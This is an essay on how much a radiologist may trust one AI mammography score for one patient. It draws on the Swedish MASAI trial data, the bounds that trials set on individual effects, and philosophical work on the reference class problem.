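# Trusting one AI output for one patient: from average trial effects to individual decisions

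## Randomized trials, AI outputs and the question about one patient

Clinicians increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that take one patient's images or records and return an output, such as a score, a mark on an image or a suggested diagnosis. Some of the best evidence for these tools comes from breast cancer screening. Suppose a 54-year-old woman without symptoms has had a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and the tool has scored it 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, can recall her for further tests or clear her until the next screening round. The radiologist knows that a large trial of this tool went well. What may the radiologist now believe about this woman, and what should the radiologist do?

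A score of 10 is a flag, indicating that disease or danger is likely enough to need attention. A score of 2 would be a dismissal, indicating that the case is normal or low-risk. Neither number is a probability. The tool is Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. About 10 percent of mammograms from women without cancer fall on each step of its scale, according to the summary on which the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared this version (Innolitics hosts a copy). A 10 therefore places an image among the most suspicious tenth or so, and by design roughly one healthy woman in ten gets that score. Most women with a 10 do not have cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found one cancer for every 14 examinations with that score. The FDA summary also includes a warning that physicians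 should not decide how to manage a patient on the tool's analysis alone.

### The vocabulary of trials and tests

A randomized trial uses chance to decide which patients get the new procedure. If a computer tosses a fair coin for each of 2,000 women, 200 of whom have a close relative with breast cancer, about 100 of those 200 will land in each group. Traits that nobody recorded also split about evenly. When the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the difference in how clinicians managed them.

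The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between the group managed with the tool and the group managed without it. If radiologists find 6 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5 per 1,000 without it, the average effect is 1 extra cancer found per 1,000. This is a net figure, and it would be the same if the tool caused radiologists to find three cancers they would have missed and miss two they would have found. Researchers usually report the average effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial.

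If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, a test might flag 8 of those 10 and also 99 of the 990 healthy women. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is then 8 in 10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 891 in 990, or 90%. Both figures start from women whose true state is already known. The radiologist has to infer the woman's state from the output, so she needs predictive values. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, is 891 in 893, or about 99.8%.

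Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 women have cancer, the same test flags 80 of the women with cancer and 90 healthy women, so nearly half of those it flags have cancer.

### What makes the tool opaque

A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask him what he saw, but Transpara shows her little more than where it found something and how high the score was.

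*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of the software, which first evens out differences in intensity between images from different manufacturers' machines. Neural networks then search the images for calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions. The software combines these findings into suspicious regions, scores each region, and bases the score for the whole examination on the most suspicious one. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the raw score in version 1.7.0, used in the Swedish trial, runs from 0 to 98, and the highest value again determines the examination's score from 1 to 10.

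A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many numerical settings. A training program adjusts them automatically, example by example, until the results fit cases with known answers. Lång and colleagues report that Transpara's developers trained it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsy results supported the annotations of more than 10,000 cancers. These annotations included regions on earlier mammograms where a cancer was visible but radiologists had not detected it.

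The result is opaque in that a person could follow every multiplication and still find no step that corresponds to a reason, such as "the edge of this mass is ragged". Transpara is also a commercial product, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) note in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they cannot share its source code. Even if the code were published, the radiologist would learn very little from it about why this image got a 10.

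The radiologist may also know things that the score does not reflect. Version 1.7.1 does not take a woman's earlier mammograms into account, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, and the FDA's (2024) clearance summary for version 2.1.0 lists comparison with earlier examinations as an addition. The radiologist can see when a spot on today's image has looked the same for six years, which the version in the trial could not take into account.

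### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place within the Swedish national screening programme, at four sites in the south-west. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening and 172 opted out. The image archive's software randomly assigned the other 105,934 to the AI group or the control group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, with 1 to 3 for the control group and 4 to 6 for the AI group.

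In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in European screening. In the AI group, Transpara first scored each examination. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, the second with access to the first's assessment. The tool also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 to 10. Readers had to review the images before turning on the marks, but they could see the overall score from the start. Lång and colleagues chose to show the score because they expected readers to raise fewer false alarms among low scores if they knew cancer was rare there, and to miss fewer cancers among high scores if they knew it was more common there.

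The top 1% of examinations carried a special label, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of them. Because radiologists made every recall decision, the trial compares two ways of organising mammogram reading, one with the tool and one without, rather than the tool against radiologists. None of its headline figures describes the tool alone.

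The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Because the new procedure would save so much reading, the investigators decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. In this non-inferiority design, the new procedure passes if the whole confidence interval stays below that margin.

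The table combines counts published by Hernström and colleagues with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | With the AI tool (53,043 women) | Without it (52,872 women) |
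|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338; 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262; 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) |
| Women recalled | 1,110; 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1,027; 1.9% (1.8–2.1) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772; 1.5% of all screened (1.4–1.6) | 765; 1.4% of all screened (1.3–1.6) |
| Positive predictive value: share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% (27.8–33.3) | 25.5% (22.9–28.3) |
| Interval cancers | 82; 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93; 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) |
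| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with the tool detected 29% more cancers (ratio 1.29, interval 1.09–1.51) and did 44.2% fewer readings. That is about one extra cancer detected per 700 women screened. Nobody can tell which of the 338 women were diagnosed because of the tool.

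The trial shows that the new procedure is not much worse on interval cancers, but leaves open whether it is better. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit is just within the 20% non-inferiority margin. Lund University announced fewer missed cancers, and the count was lower, but the evidence for a reduction is weaker than some of the coverage suggests.

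The sensitivity figures count every interval cancer as a miss. In the AI group, screening detected 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420, or 80.5%. A miss is not always a misreading, because some interval cancers grow after the screening. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

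The same counts add up to 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomization made the groups alike at the start, so apart from chance, the extra 65 must be either cancers found earlier or cases of overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

The tumour data from Hernström and colleagues suggest that the tool helped detect cancers earlier. Of the 76 additional cancers at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, or confined to the place where they arose. Each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type that raises the most worry about overdiagnosis. Radiologists detected fewer invasive lobular cancers with the tool (31) than without it (40), but chance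 could explain the difference.

It is not known whether fewer women will die. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses had breast cancer mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality. She may be right, but in MASAI that rate did not differ between the groups by more than chance could explain.

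The results may not apply in other settings. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, and in November 2026 England launched a trial that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

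### Three questions

The radiologist with a 10 on her screen faces three questions that are easy to run together.

MASAI gives good grounds to think that the tool helps on average with detection and workload in a programme like the Swedish one. Whether it helps on average is a policy question, and the people who run screening programmes need the answer most.

A flag is true if the woman it concerns has cancer. The trial's average results were favourable, but in the AI group 772 women were recalled and found not to have cancer, and 82 had a cancer that screening did not find. Conversely, a tool that marked only the cancers every radiologist already sees would be right each time but would change nothing. Hernström and colleagues show one mammogram that scored 10, on which the tool had circled a small mass with spiky edges. The radiologists recalled the woman, and she had an invasive cancer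 5 millimetres across that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The flag was true, but the radiologists had to decide on the recall before anyone knew that.

Whether acting on the output is best for this patient depends on the consequences of the action as well as on whether the output is correct. A recall can be the right decision even if the flag proves false, because a few more images would harm the woman far less than a missed cancer would. A true flag can also lead to harm, for instance when a frail woman of 80 is treated for a slow-growing cancer that she would never have noticed. The choice of action matters too, since a score too weak to justify a biopsy may be enough to justify a scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI tool rated as high-risk. The rate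 of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan.

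## What an average benefit implies about a single flag or dismissal

MASAI gave Swedish radiologists good reason to read mammograms with Transpara, but the tool's good result among 106,000 women is compatible with most of its flags being false. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 therefore can't infer from that result that the tool is probably right about her patient.

### What the trial tested

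MASAI compared two policies for handling everyone who comes to be screened. Hernström and colleagues counted each woman in the group she was assigned to, whatever happened to her images afterwards. In the AI group, 368 examinations never received a score, mostly because the software failed. Radiologists read them in the ordinary way, and those women still count towards the AI group's results.

The trial's average result also includes the women whose flags the radiologists rejected. In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång and colleagues, 2,875 examinations received the tool's highest score, 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of these women and cleared the other 2,459. The policy that did well therefore relied on trained readers, who set aside about six out of seven of the tool's highest-risk flags. A clinic that recalled every woman with a 10 would have a recall rate above 7%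 instead of about 2%, and MASAI did not test that policy.

The philosophers Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, describe a diagnostic tool as "causally upstream of treatment". Unlike a drug, which acts on the patient's body, the tool's output acts on a clinician, who may ignore it or might have chosen the same treatment without it. They conclude that a trial of such a tool should show how it changed decisions as well as whether patients did better.

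Results from other screening programmes also suggest that much depends on the procedure around the software. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by a fifth in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers think that whether recalls rise or fall depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, not on the algorithm.

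Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how a trial can compare the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone by randomizing whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. They applied the method to judges who saw a risk score before deciding whether to impose cash bail, and found that the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. The method can also indicate when a decision-maker should follow a recommendation, but only for kinds of cases. A recommendation that is usually worth following for one kind of case can still be wrong in a particular case of that kind.

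### Average effect, predictive value and the effect on one woman

For a woman who has breast cancer when she is screened, let Y(1) be 1 if screening with the tool would detect the cancer and 0 if not, and define Y(0) the same way for double reading without the tool. The average effect on detection is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all such women. This equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so researchers can estimate the two means in different groups of women and subtract. In the final results from Gommers and colleagues, the estimates are the two sensitivities, 80.5% with the tool and 73.8% without it, a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

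The positive predictive value, P(cancer | flag), describes one procedure without comparing it to another. A trial can show a large average effect even when most flags are false, provided radiologists can sort the true from the false with little extra work or harm to patients.

The effect on one woman is her Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if only the new procedure would detect her cancer, −1 if only the old one would, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. Nobody observes this number, because her mammogram goes through only one procedure. Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?* that a change with an average effect of zero can still do harm, since as many people may lose as gain.

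In MASAI, for example, the two groups had almost the same number of false alarms, 772 with the tool and 765 without it, but the tool may have greatly changed which women got them. The 772 could be nearly the same women whom double reading would have recalled, or they could all be women whom double reading would have cleared.

### How many cancers could the better procedure miss?

The trial does limit how many women with cancer could have been better off under the old procedure. If both sensitivities applied to the same 1,000 cancers, the new procedure would find 805 and the old one 738. The number that only the old procedure would find depends on how many both would find, and the table shows three possibilities.

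| Of 1,000 cancers | Greatest possible overlap | Detections unrelated | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both procedures find | 738 | 594 | 543 |
| Only the new procedure finds | 67 | 211 | 262 |
| Only the old procedure finds | 0 | 144 | 195 |
| Neither finds | 195 | 51 | 0 |

Every column has the same two sensitivities and the same average effect, so the new procedure could find between 6.7% and 26.2% of cancers that the old one misses, and miss between 0% and 19.5% that the old one finds. In general, the share made worse off lies between max(m₀ − m₁, 0) and min(m₀, 1 − m₁), where m₁ and m₀ are the success rates with and without the change. Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest possible without further information about the patients. The upper limit here is 19.5% because the new procedure misses 195 cancers, and the old one can find at most all of them.

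The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats the sensitivities as exact, although the confidence interval for the AI group alone would put the 19.5% anywhere between 15.8% and 23.6%. It assumes that each cancer has a settled result under each procedure, although much may depend on which radiologist reads the images. It also assumes one set of cancers, although the AI group had 65 more known cancers than the control group. This last assumption matters less for the 19.5% than for the other figures, because screening in the AI group missed 82 of the 420 known cancers and double reading could have found at most those 82.

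The true figure is probably well below that ceiling, which could be reached only if every cancer were detectable by at least one of the two procedures. Some cancers are not visible on a mammogram. If 100 of the 1,000 were beyond both procedures, the old one could find at most 95 that the new one misses. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) narrows the range further by assuming that detection by one procedure does not make detection by the other less likely. This is reasonable here because a large mass in a fatty breast is easy to find under either procedure and a faint one is hard to find under both. The ceiling then falls to m₀(1 − m₁), or 14.4%, as shown in the middle column of the table.

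A larger trial would estimate the 80.5% and 73.8% more precisely but would not measure the overlap, because each woman would still go through only one procedure. Reading the same images both ways would help. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could analyse them again with newer algorithms. Running the tool on the control group's images would show how many of the 262 cancers found there it would have scored low, but not what a radiologist would have done after seeing those scores.

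### The value of a flag

To interpret a single flag, the radiologist needs the predictive value, and the interim report gives the numbers. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score in an analysis they added after the trial began.

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 3,139 | 65 | 7 | 2.2 |
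| 9 | 3,212 | 116 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |

The cancer detection rate among women with a score of 10 is about twelve times the rate in the AI group as a whole, so the flag is quite informative. Still, about 93% of these women had no detected cancer.

The count leaves out interval cancers, which had not yet been diagnosed, but including them would change the result little. At the final rate of 1.55 per 1,000, about 62 women in the interim AI group would later have had one. Even if all 62 had scored 10, cancers would make up only 9.4% of the examinations with that score.

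Among women with a score of 10, the cancer rate depends heavily on whether the examination also has the special label for the most suspicious 1% or so. Of the 490 women with the label, 136 had a cancer that screening detected, more than one in four. The remaining 2,385 women with a 10 had 72 cancers, or one in 33. If the radiologist applied the labelled group's rate to a 10 without the label, she would greatly overestimate the chance of cancer. Deciding which group's rate to use is a separate problem.

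False flags are just as common with other software. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues applied two other models to about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms and counted the top 5% of scores as positive (*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Slightly under 90% of those positives were not cancer. They also reviewed 120 examinations that both models had placed in the top 5% but that were not followed by a cancer diagnosis within six years. In about 70% of these, the models had marked only calcifications, usually faint ones of a type that is often benign. None of the marks was on a spiculated mass (a lump with spiky edges), the most common finding in a comparison set of 120 cancers.

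### The value of a dismissal

Dismissals are nearly always right. In MASAI's interim data, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Adding all 62 expected interval cancers to this group would raise the rate to 2.2 per 1,000, so at least 99.7% of these women had no cancer that was found within two years. But even a tool that gave every woman a low score would be right about 99.2% of the time, because that share of all women in the AI group had no such cancer.

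More worrying, the rare wrong dismissals can include cancers that radiologists consider clearly visible. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) ran an older version of Transpara on 9,581 mammograms that two radiologists had already read. Just over half scored 1 to 5. If a clinic had left those mammograms unread, it would have missed 7 of the 68 cancers the radiologists had found. Three experienced breast radiologists judged all but one of the seven to be clearly visible. Six appeared as spiculated masses. Three were small tumours of a type with an excellent prognosis, but three others were 20 millimetres across, and one of these was of the most aggressive grade. The researchers could not work out why the tool had missed them.

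These seven cases warrant some caution. Radiologists had found all 68 cancers at screening, so most were bound to be visible to a radiologist, and the panel had the pathology reports. The number is also small, so the confidence interval for the share missed is wide, from 3% to 18%. In the same data, no cancer had a score of 1 or 2.

The tool has improved since then. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) studied 949 screen-detected cancers with the version that MASAI used, and only 26 had scores of 1 to 7. Four radiologists reviewed 24 of these and judged five visible enough to count as the tool's misses. After comparing the images with earlier ones, they classed 14 of the 24 as new lesions and five more as developing ones. A radiologist can see such changes by comparing a patient's current and earlier mammograms.

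Other wrong dismissals involve images with no visible sign of cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review of screening with a layered form of mammography, covered 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had low scores from the tool (1 to 7). Even in hindsight, radiologists classed 12 of those 19 screening images as truly negative. In those 12 cases, a radiologist would have had no visible reason to reject the tool's low score.

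### From a good policy to a good act

A defender of the tool can accept all this and still argue that the radiologist should act on the output, because doctors routinely act on averages. If a drug cuts strokes from 4 to 3 in every 100 patients, a doctor prescribes it without knowing whether this patient will benefit, and few would call the prescription unjustified. On this view, a proven policy justifies each act that follows it, including those that turn out badly.

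If a clinician knows certain facts about a patient and nothing else that bears on the outcome, her best estimate of the effect on that patient is the average effect among patients who share those facts. Kallus notes that choosing the option with the better average for each such group produces the most good outcomes and also gives the fewest people the option that was worse for them. A clinician who departs from the averages out of concern for individuals should therefore expect to give more of them the worse option. The 19.5% is no reason to send this woman back to double reading, because the clinician cannot tell whether she is among those whom the new procedure would fail.

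Harm done by a treatment arguably counts for more than harm it fails to prevent. Wu and colleagues imagine a drug that saves 80% of one group and kills the other 20%, while in a second group it saves 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. Survival rises by 60 percentage points in both groups, yet they think doctors should reconsider giving the drug to the first group. Someone who judges treatments by their average effect would reply that a death from the drug is no worse for the patient than a death without it. This dispute is about how to weigh harms, and settling it would not tell the radiologist whether a given output is correct.

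The defender's argument is sound enough to justify using Transpara in a programme like the Swedish one, but it has limits as a reason to act on a single output. MASAI's policy left every decision to the radiologists, who could reject obvious false positives even in the top 1% of risk scores. So a radiologist who recalls a woman only because of a Transpara score of 10 is not following the policy the trial tested, and she cannot cite the trial's results to justify the recall.

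The other limit is the condition that she knows nothing else relevant to the outcome. This condition fails when she can see that the tool has made a mistake.

### When the radiologist can see the mistake

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from Johns Hopkins, where radiologists use a later version of Transpara. The tool circled a bright spot on a mammogram and scored it 72 on a scale that runs to 98. The spot was a metal clip, which doctors leave in the breast to show where they took a biopsy. In another woman, the tool marked a surgical scar that had not changed since her previous examinations.

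Proof that a policy of following the tool's outputs works does not justify following every output. The radiologist has no good reason to investigate the flagged clip, even though the tool has a good record in other women. A flag's predictive value is an average over marks on tumours, harmless calcifications and clips, and that average no longer applies once she recognises that this mark is on a metal clip.

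Although the mark was a mistake, the woman may still have a tumour elsewhere in the breast. The tool marks no more than two findings on each view, so Ambinder and colleagues suggest that marking a clip or a scar may prevent it from marking a cancer. Among women with clips, about 5% of those in the tool's highest risk category had cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women with clips. The radiologist should disregard the mark but still read the rest of the image.

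The same reasoning applies to dismissals, where more is at stake. One of the seven cancers in the older Swedish study was a spiculated mass 7 millimetres across, on a mammogram that the tool had scored 3. Only a tiny fraction of women with low scores have cancer, but a woman with a visible mass like that is more likely to have it than a typical woman with a low score. If the radiologist cleared her because low scores are nearly always right, she would be ignoring what she saw on the mammogram. In MASAI, the six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 were found at screening because radiologists could recall women the tool had rated low-risk.

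The defender can amend the policy to "follow the output unless you can see that it is wrong". This handles the clip and the mass correctly, and it is close to what MASAI's radiologists did. But the defender then gives up the claim that the average benefit is enough to justify each act, because the radiologist must judge every case herself to know whether the exception applies.

The amended policy also depends on how well radiologists recognise the tool's mistakes, and they can wrongly dismiss a correct flag. Ambinder and colleagues found 18 interval cancers among women whose mammograms a radiologist had read with the tool's marks available. In three of them, the tool had marked the spot where doctors later found the cancer, but the radiologist had not recalled the woman. All three examinations had intermediate scores, as did about a third of all the examinations in the study, so the radiologists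 were not obviously careless. Earlier images may help radiologists recognise false flags. In the review by Martiniussen and colleagues, radiologists rated 93% of the false flags as plainly negative when they had earlier mammograms to compare, and 58% of a similar set when they did not. The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so both figures are probably higher than they would be in practice.

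There is some evidence that confident experts do worse when they defer to an AI tool. Genin and Grote describe an experiment by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the help of AI. Experienced dermatologists who were sure of a diagnosis seldom changed it to agree with the tool, but when they did, the change tended to be for the worse. Less experienced dermatologists often accepted the tool's answer even when they had been very confident of their own, and on the whole they benefited significantly from it.

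## The reference class problem: which group of patients an output speaks for

In MASAI, the cancer rate among women with a score of 10 was 7.2%. A radiologist who applies that rate to one patient is treating women with that score as the patient's reference class, the group whose observed frequency serves as the probability for one person. But the patient also belongs to other groups with very different cancer rates, such as everyone who came for screening, or the women whose 10 came with the special label.

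P(D | G) is the share of a group G that has breast cancer (D). If the woman belongs to two groups, G₁ and G₂, and P(D | G₁) differs from P(D | G₂), each figure is correct for its group, but the data don't show which one to use for her. Larger studies would make both figures more precise without helping her radiologist choose. Her radiologist also can't calculate the frequency among women who belong to both groups, P(D | G₁ and G₂), from these two figures alone, and it can be higher or lower than both.

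### One woman in several groups

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women with a score of 10, 700 have cancer. That rate is close to the one in MASAI, but the other counts below are invented. In some women, the spot the tool marked looks the same on mammograms from earlier years. A few have a lump a doctor can feel.

| Group | Women | With cancer | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |
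| Score of 10, marked spot unchanged for years | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Score of 10, lump | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Score of 10, unchanged spot and lump | 50 | not counted | 0% to 80% |

A radiologist who knows only the score should expect cancer in 7 of every 100 such women. If she opens the earlier images and finds the spot unchanged, the figure falls to 1%. If she instead learns that the woman has a lump, it rises to 40%. The woman's body is the same in each case, so the figure changes only because the radiologist has different information.

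The last row is harder to estimate. At most 40 of the 50 women with both features can have cancer, because only 40 women with an unchanged spot have it. Possibly none of the 50 does, since the 80 women with lumps who have cancer could all be among the other 150. If a lump multiplied the odds of cancer by the same factor in women with an unchanged spot as in all women with a 10, about 4 of the 50 would have cancer, or 8%. That assumption could be badly wrong. If the lump is in the other breast, the unchanged spot has little bearing on it, and the figure is probably nearer 40%.

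MASAI's radiologists were already dividing the group in a similar way. Among women with a score of 10, half of those they recalled had cancer. The share among those they cleared can't have been much above 2.5%, even if every interval cancer expected in the whole AI group occurred among them. The 7.2% was therefore an average over two very different sets of women, whom the radiologists could tell apart fairly well.

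### From Venn to Hájek

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866. He wrote that every individual thing has countless observable properties and so belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". Stern (2010) quotes this passage in criticizing modern risk scores in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard statement in 1949 and proposed dealing with it by using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

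The rule's two demands conflict. Every further property narrows the class and leaves fewer patients to count, until the class contains only the woman herself, with a frequency of 0 or 1 that nobody knows before a biopsy. Sometimes there is also no narrowest class. Women with an unchanged spot and women with a lump form overlapping groups, but neither group contains the other. Reichenbach thought nobody should draw a conclusion in such cases until someone has collected data on the overlap. That is sensible advice for a researcher, but a radiologist has to decide whether to recall the woman or clear her without waiting for those data.

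Wesley Salmon added a test for which properties to consider. Within a group A, a property C is statistically relevant to the disease if P(D | A and C) differs from P(D | A). Salmon advised dividing the group by every property known to be relevant and by no irrelevant ones, then using the resulting class, which he called homogeneous. This prevents pointless narrowing because it excludes the weekday of the appointment but keeps the unchanged spot. However, what counts as homogeneous depends on what people know. Women with a score of 10 are a homogeneous class for someone who has only the score, but not for someone who can also open the earlier images.

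The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other definitions of probability as well as the one based on frequency. If a probability is a physical tendency of some set-up to produce an outcome, we must decide which features of the set-up count. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, we must decide which evidence to use. If it is a degree of belief, we face a dilemma. When any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the problem disappears, but so does any reason to let probabilities guide action. When beliefs have to fit the evidence, the believer must again choose among frequencies. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) uses this dilemma against a more recent proposal.

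Hájek thought the question of which number is the woman's real probability disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. The table then contains no contradiction, because the probability can be 7% given a 10 and 1% given both a 10 and an unchanged spot. But he conceded that we still have to ask which conditional probability should guide belief and action, and the radiologist needs an answer to that question.

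### From a trial to a patient

Clinicians usually get from a study to a patient in two steps, which *The Risk GP Model* (Fuller and Flores, 2015) calls generalization and particularization. Generalization carries a frequency, or the size of a treatment's effect, from the people studied to a wider target population. Particularization turns the frequency in that population into a probability for one member. For example, 7.2% of the women in MASAI with a score of 10 had a detected cancer. A clinician would infer that about 7.2% of women with that score at this clinic have one, and then that the probability for this woman is about 7.2%.

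A study's result generalizes only if the study population resembles the target population in whatever affects the result. Random sampling from the target population would be good evidence of that, but drug trials seldom sample at random, and many exclude older patients and those with several diseases. MASAI's sample was more representative than most because it enrolled nearly everyone who came for screening at its sites, but a clinic in another country can't rely on this. It would need to know what affects the frequency of cancer among women with a score of 10, such as their ages and the type of mammography machine, and whether those factors are distributed the same way there. Fuller and Flores cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who doubts that anyone ever has such knowledge in full. The clinic could instead count the cancers among its own patients who score 10, and would then have to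 assume much less.

Particularization gets less attention in the medical literature, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the patient really belongs to the group. Fuller and Flores illustrate this with an urn in which half the balls are freckled and half of the freckled balls are orange, while no other ball is. Someone who draws a ball without seeing whether it has freckles should put the probability of orange at 25%, not 50%. In general,

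P(D) = P(D | F) × P(F) + P(D | not F) × P(not F),

where F is membership of the group.

A woman with a 10 clearly belongs to the group of women with a 10, because the number is on the screen, but the radiologist has to judge whether her spot is unchanged. In the imaginary group, 660 of the 6,000 women without an unchanged spot have cancer, or 11%. If the radiologist is only 80% sure that the spot is unchanged, the probability of cancer is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%, or 3%, rather than the 1% she would get by treating her reading as certain.

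The second assumption is that every member of the group is equally likely to be the patient being assessed. If 2 patients in a group of 100 will have a heart attack and a doctor picks one patient at random, the probability is 2%. If one of those two is ten times as likely as anyone else to be picked, it rises to about 10%. Something similar happens when doctors choose to assess cardiac risk in patients with vague chest symptoms. Routine screening largely avoids the problem, since the software scores almost every examination. If a hospital ran the tool only on images that already worried a doctor, a score of 10 would probably mean a higher chance of cancer than it did in MASAI.

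Fuller and Flores object that even when both assumptions hold, the result is often "not particular enough", because it leaves out other things the clinician knows. They recommend acting on the narrowest informative class for which the clinician can reasonably judge the probability. If a patient at high cardiac risk reports crushing chest pain, for example, the clinician should go by the chance of a heart attack in high-risk patients with such pain.

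They offer this as an intuition and do not defend it. It is looser than Reichenbach's rule because it allows a reasonable judgement to rest on experience where no reliable statistics exist. A radiologist needs to rely on experience in this way because her hospital is unlikely to have counted cancers among women with a 10 and an unchanged spot. But her estimate for that narrower group may be wrong, and she has no counts to check it against.

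### Probability as a degree of belief

Five years later, one of the two, Fuller (2020), asked what the final number means. He argues in *Epidemiological Evidence* that evidence-based medicine treats a patient's risk as a propensity, a physical tendency in the patient towards some outcome. A die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3% propensity to land on grey, and one could discover this by examining the die. Medical studies instead leave the clinician more like someone who has drawn a ball, unseen, from an urn in which 3 of 100 balls are grey. She knows what is in the urn but has learned nothing about the particular ball she drew.

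Fuller has other reasons for doubting the propensity reading. Heart attacks result from bodily mechanisms that may not involve chance at all. And if patients' propensities do exist and differ widely, the group's average will be wrong for most of them. His examples concern future events. A propensity fits a mammogram even less well, because the woman either already has cancer or does not.

Fuller proposes that the probability is a credence, the degree of belief a rational person should hold if the study is her evidence. If the 10 is all the radiologist has to go on, she should be 7% confident that the patient has cancer. If she has independent evidence, she can start from 7% and update. The 7% expresses her uncertainty about which women with a 10 the patient resembles, not something inside the patient, so differences among those women don't make it inaccurate. Fuller admits that part of the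 problem remains, because the credence still comes from a fact about a population and not from facts particular to the person.

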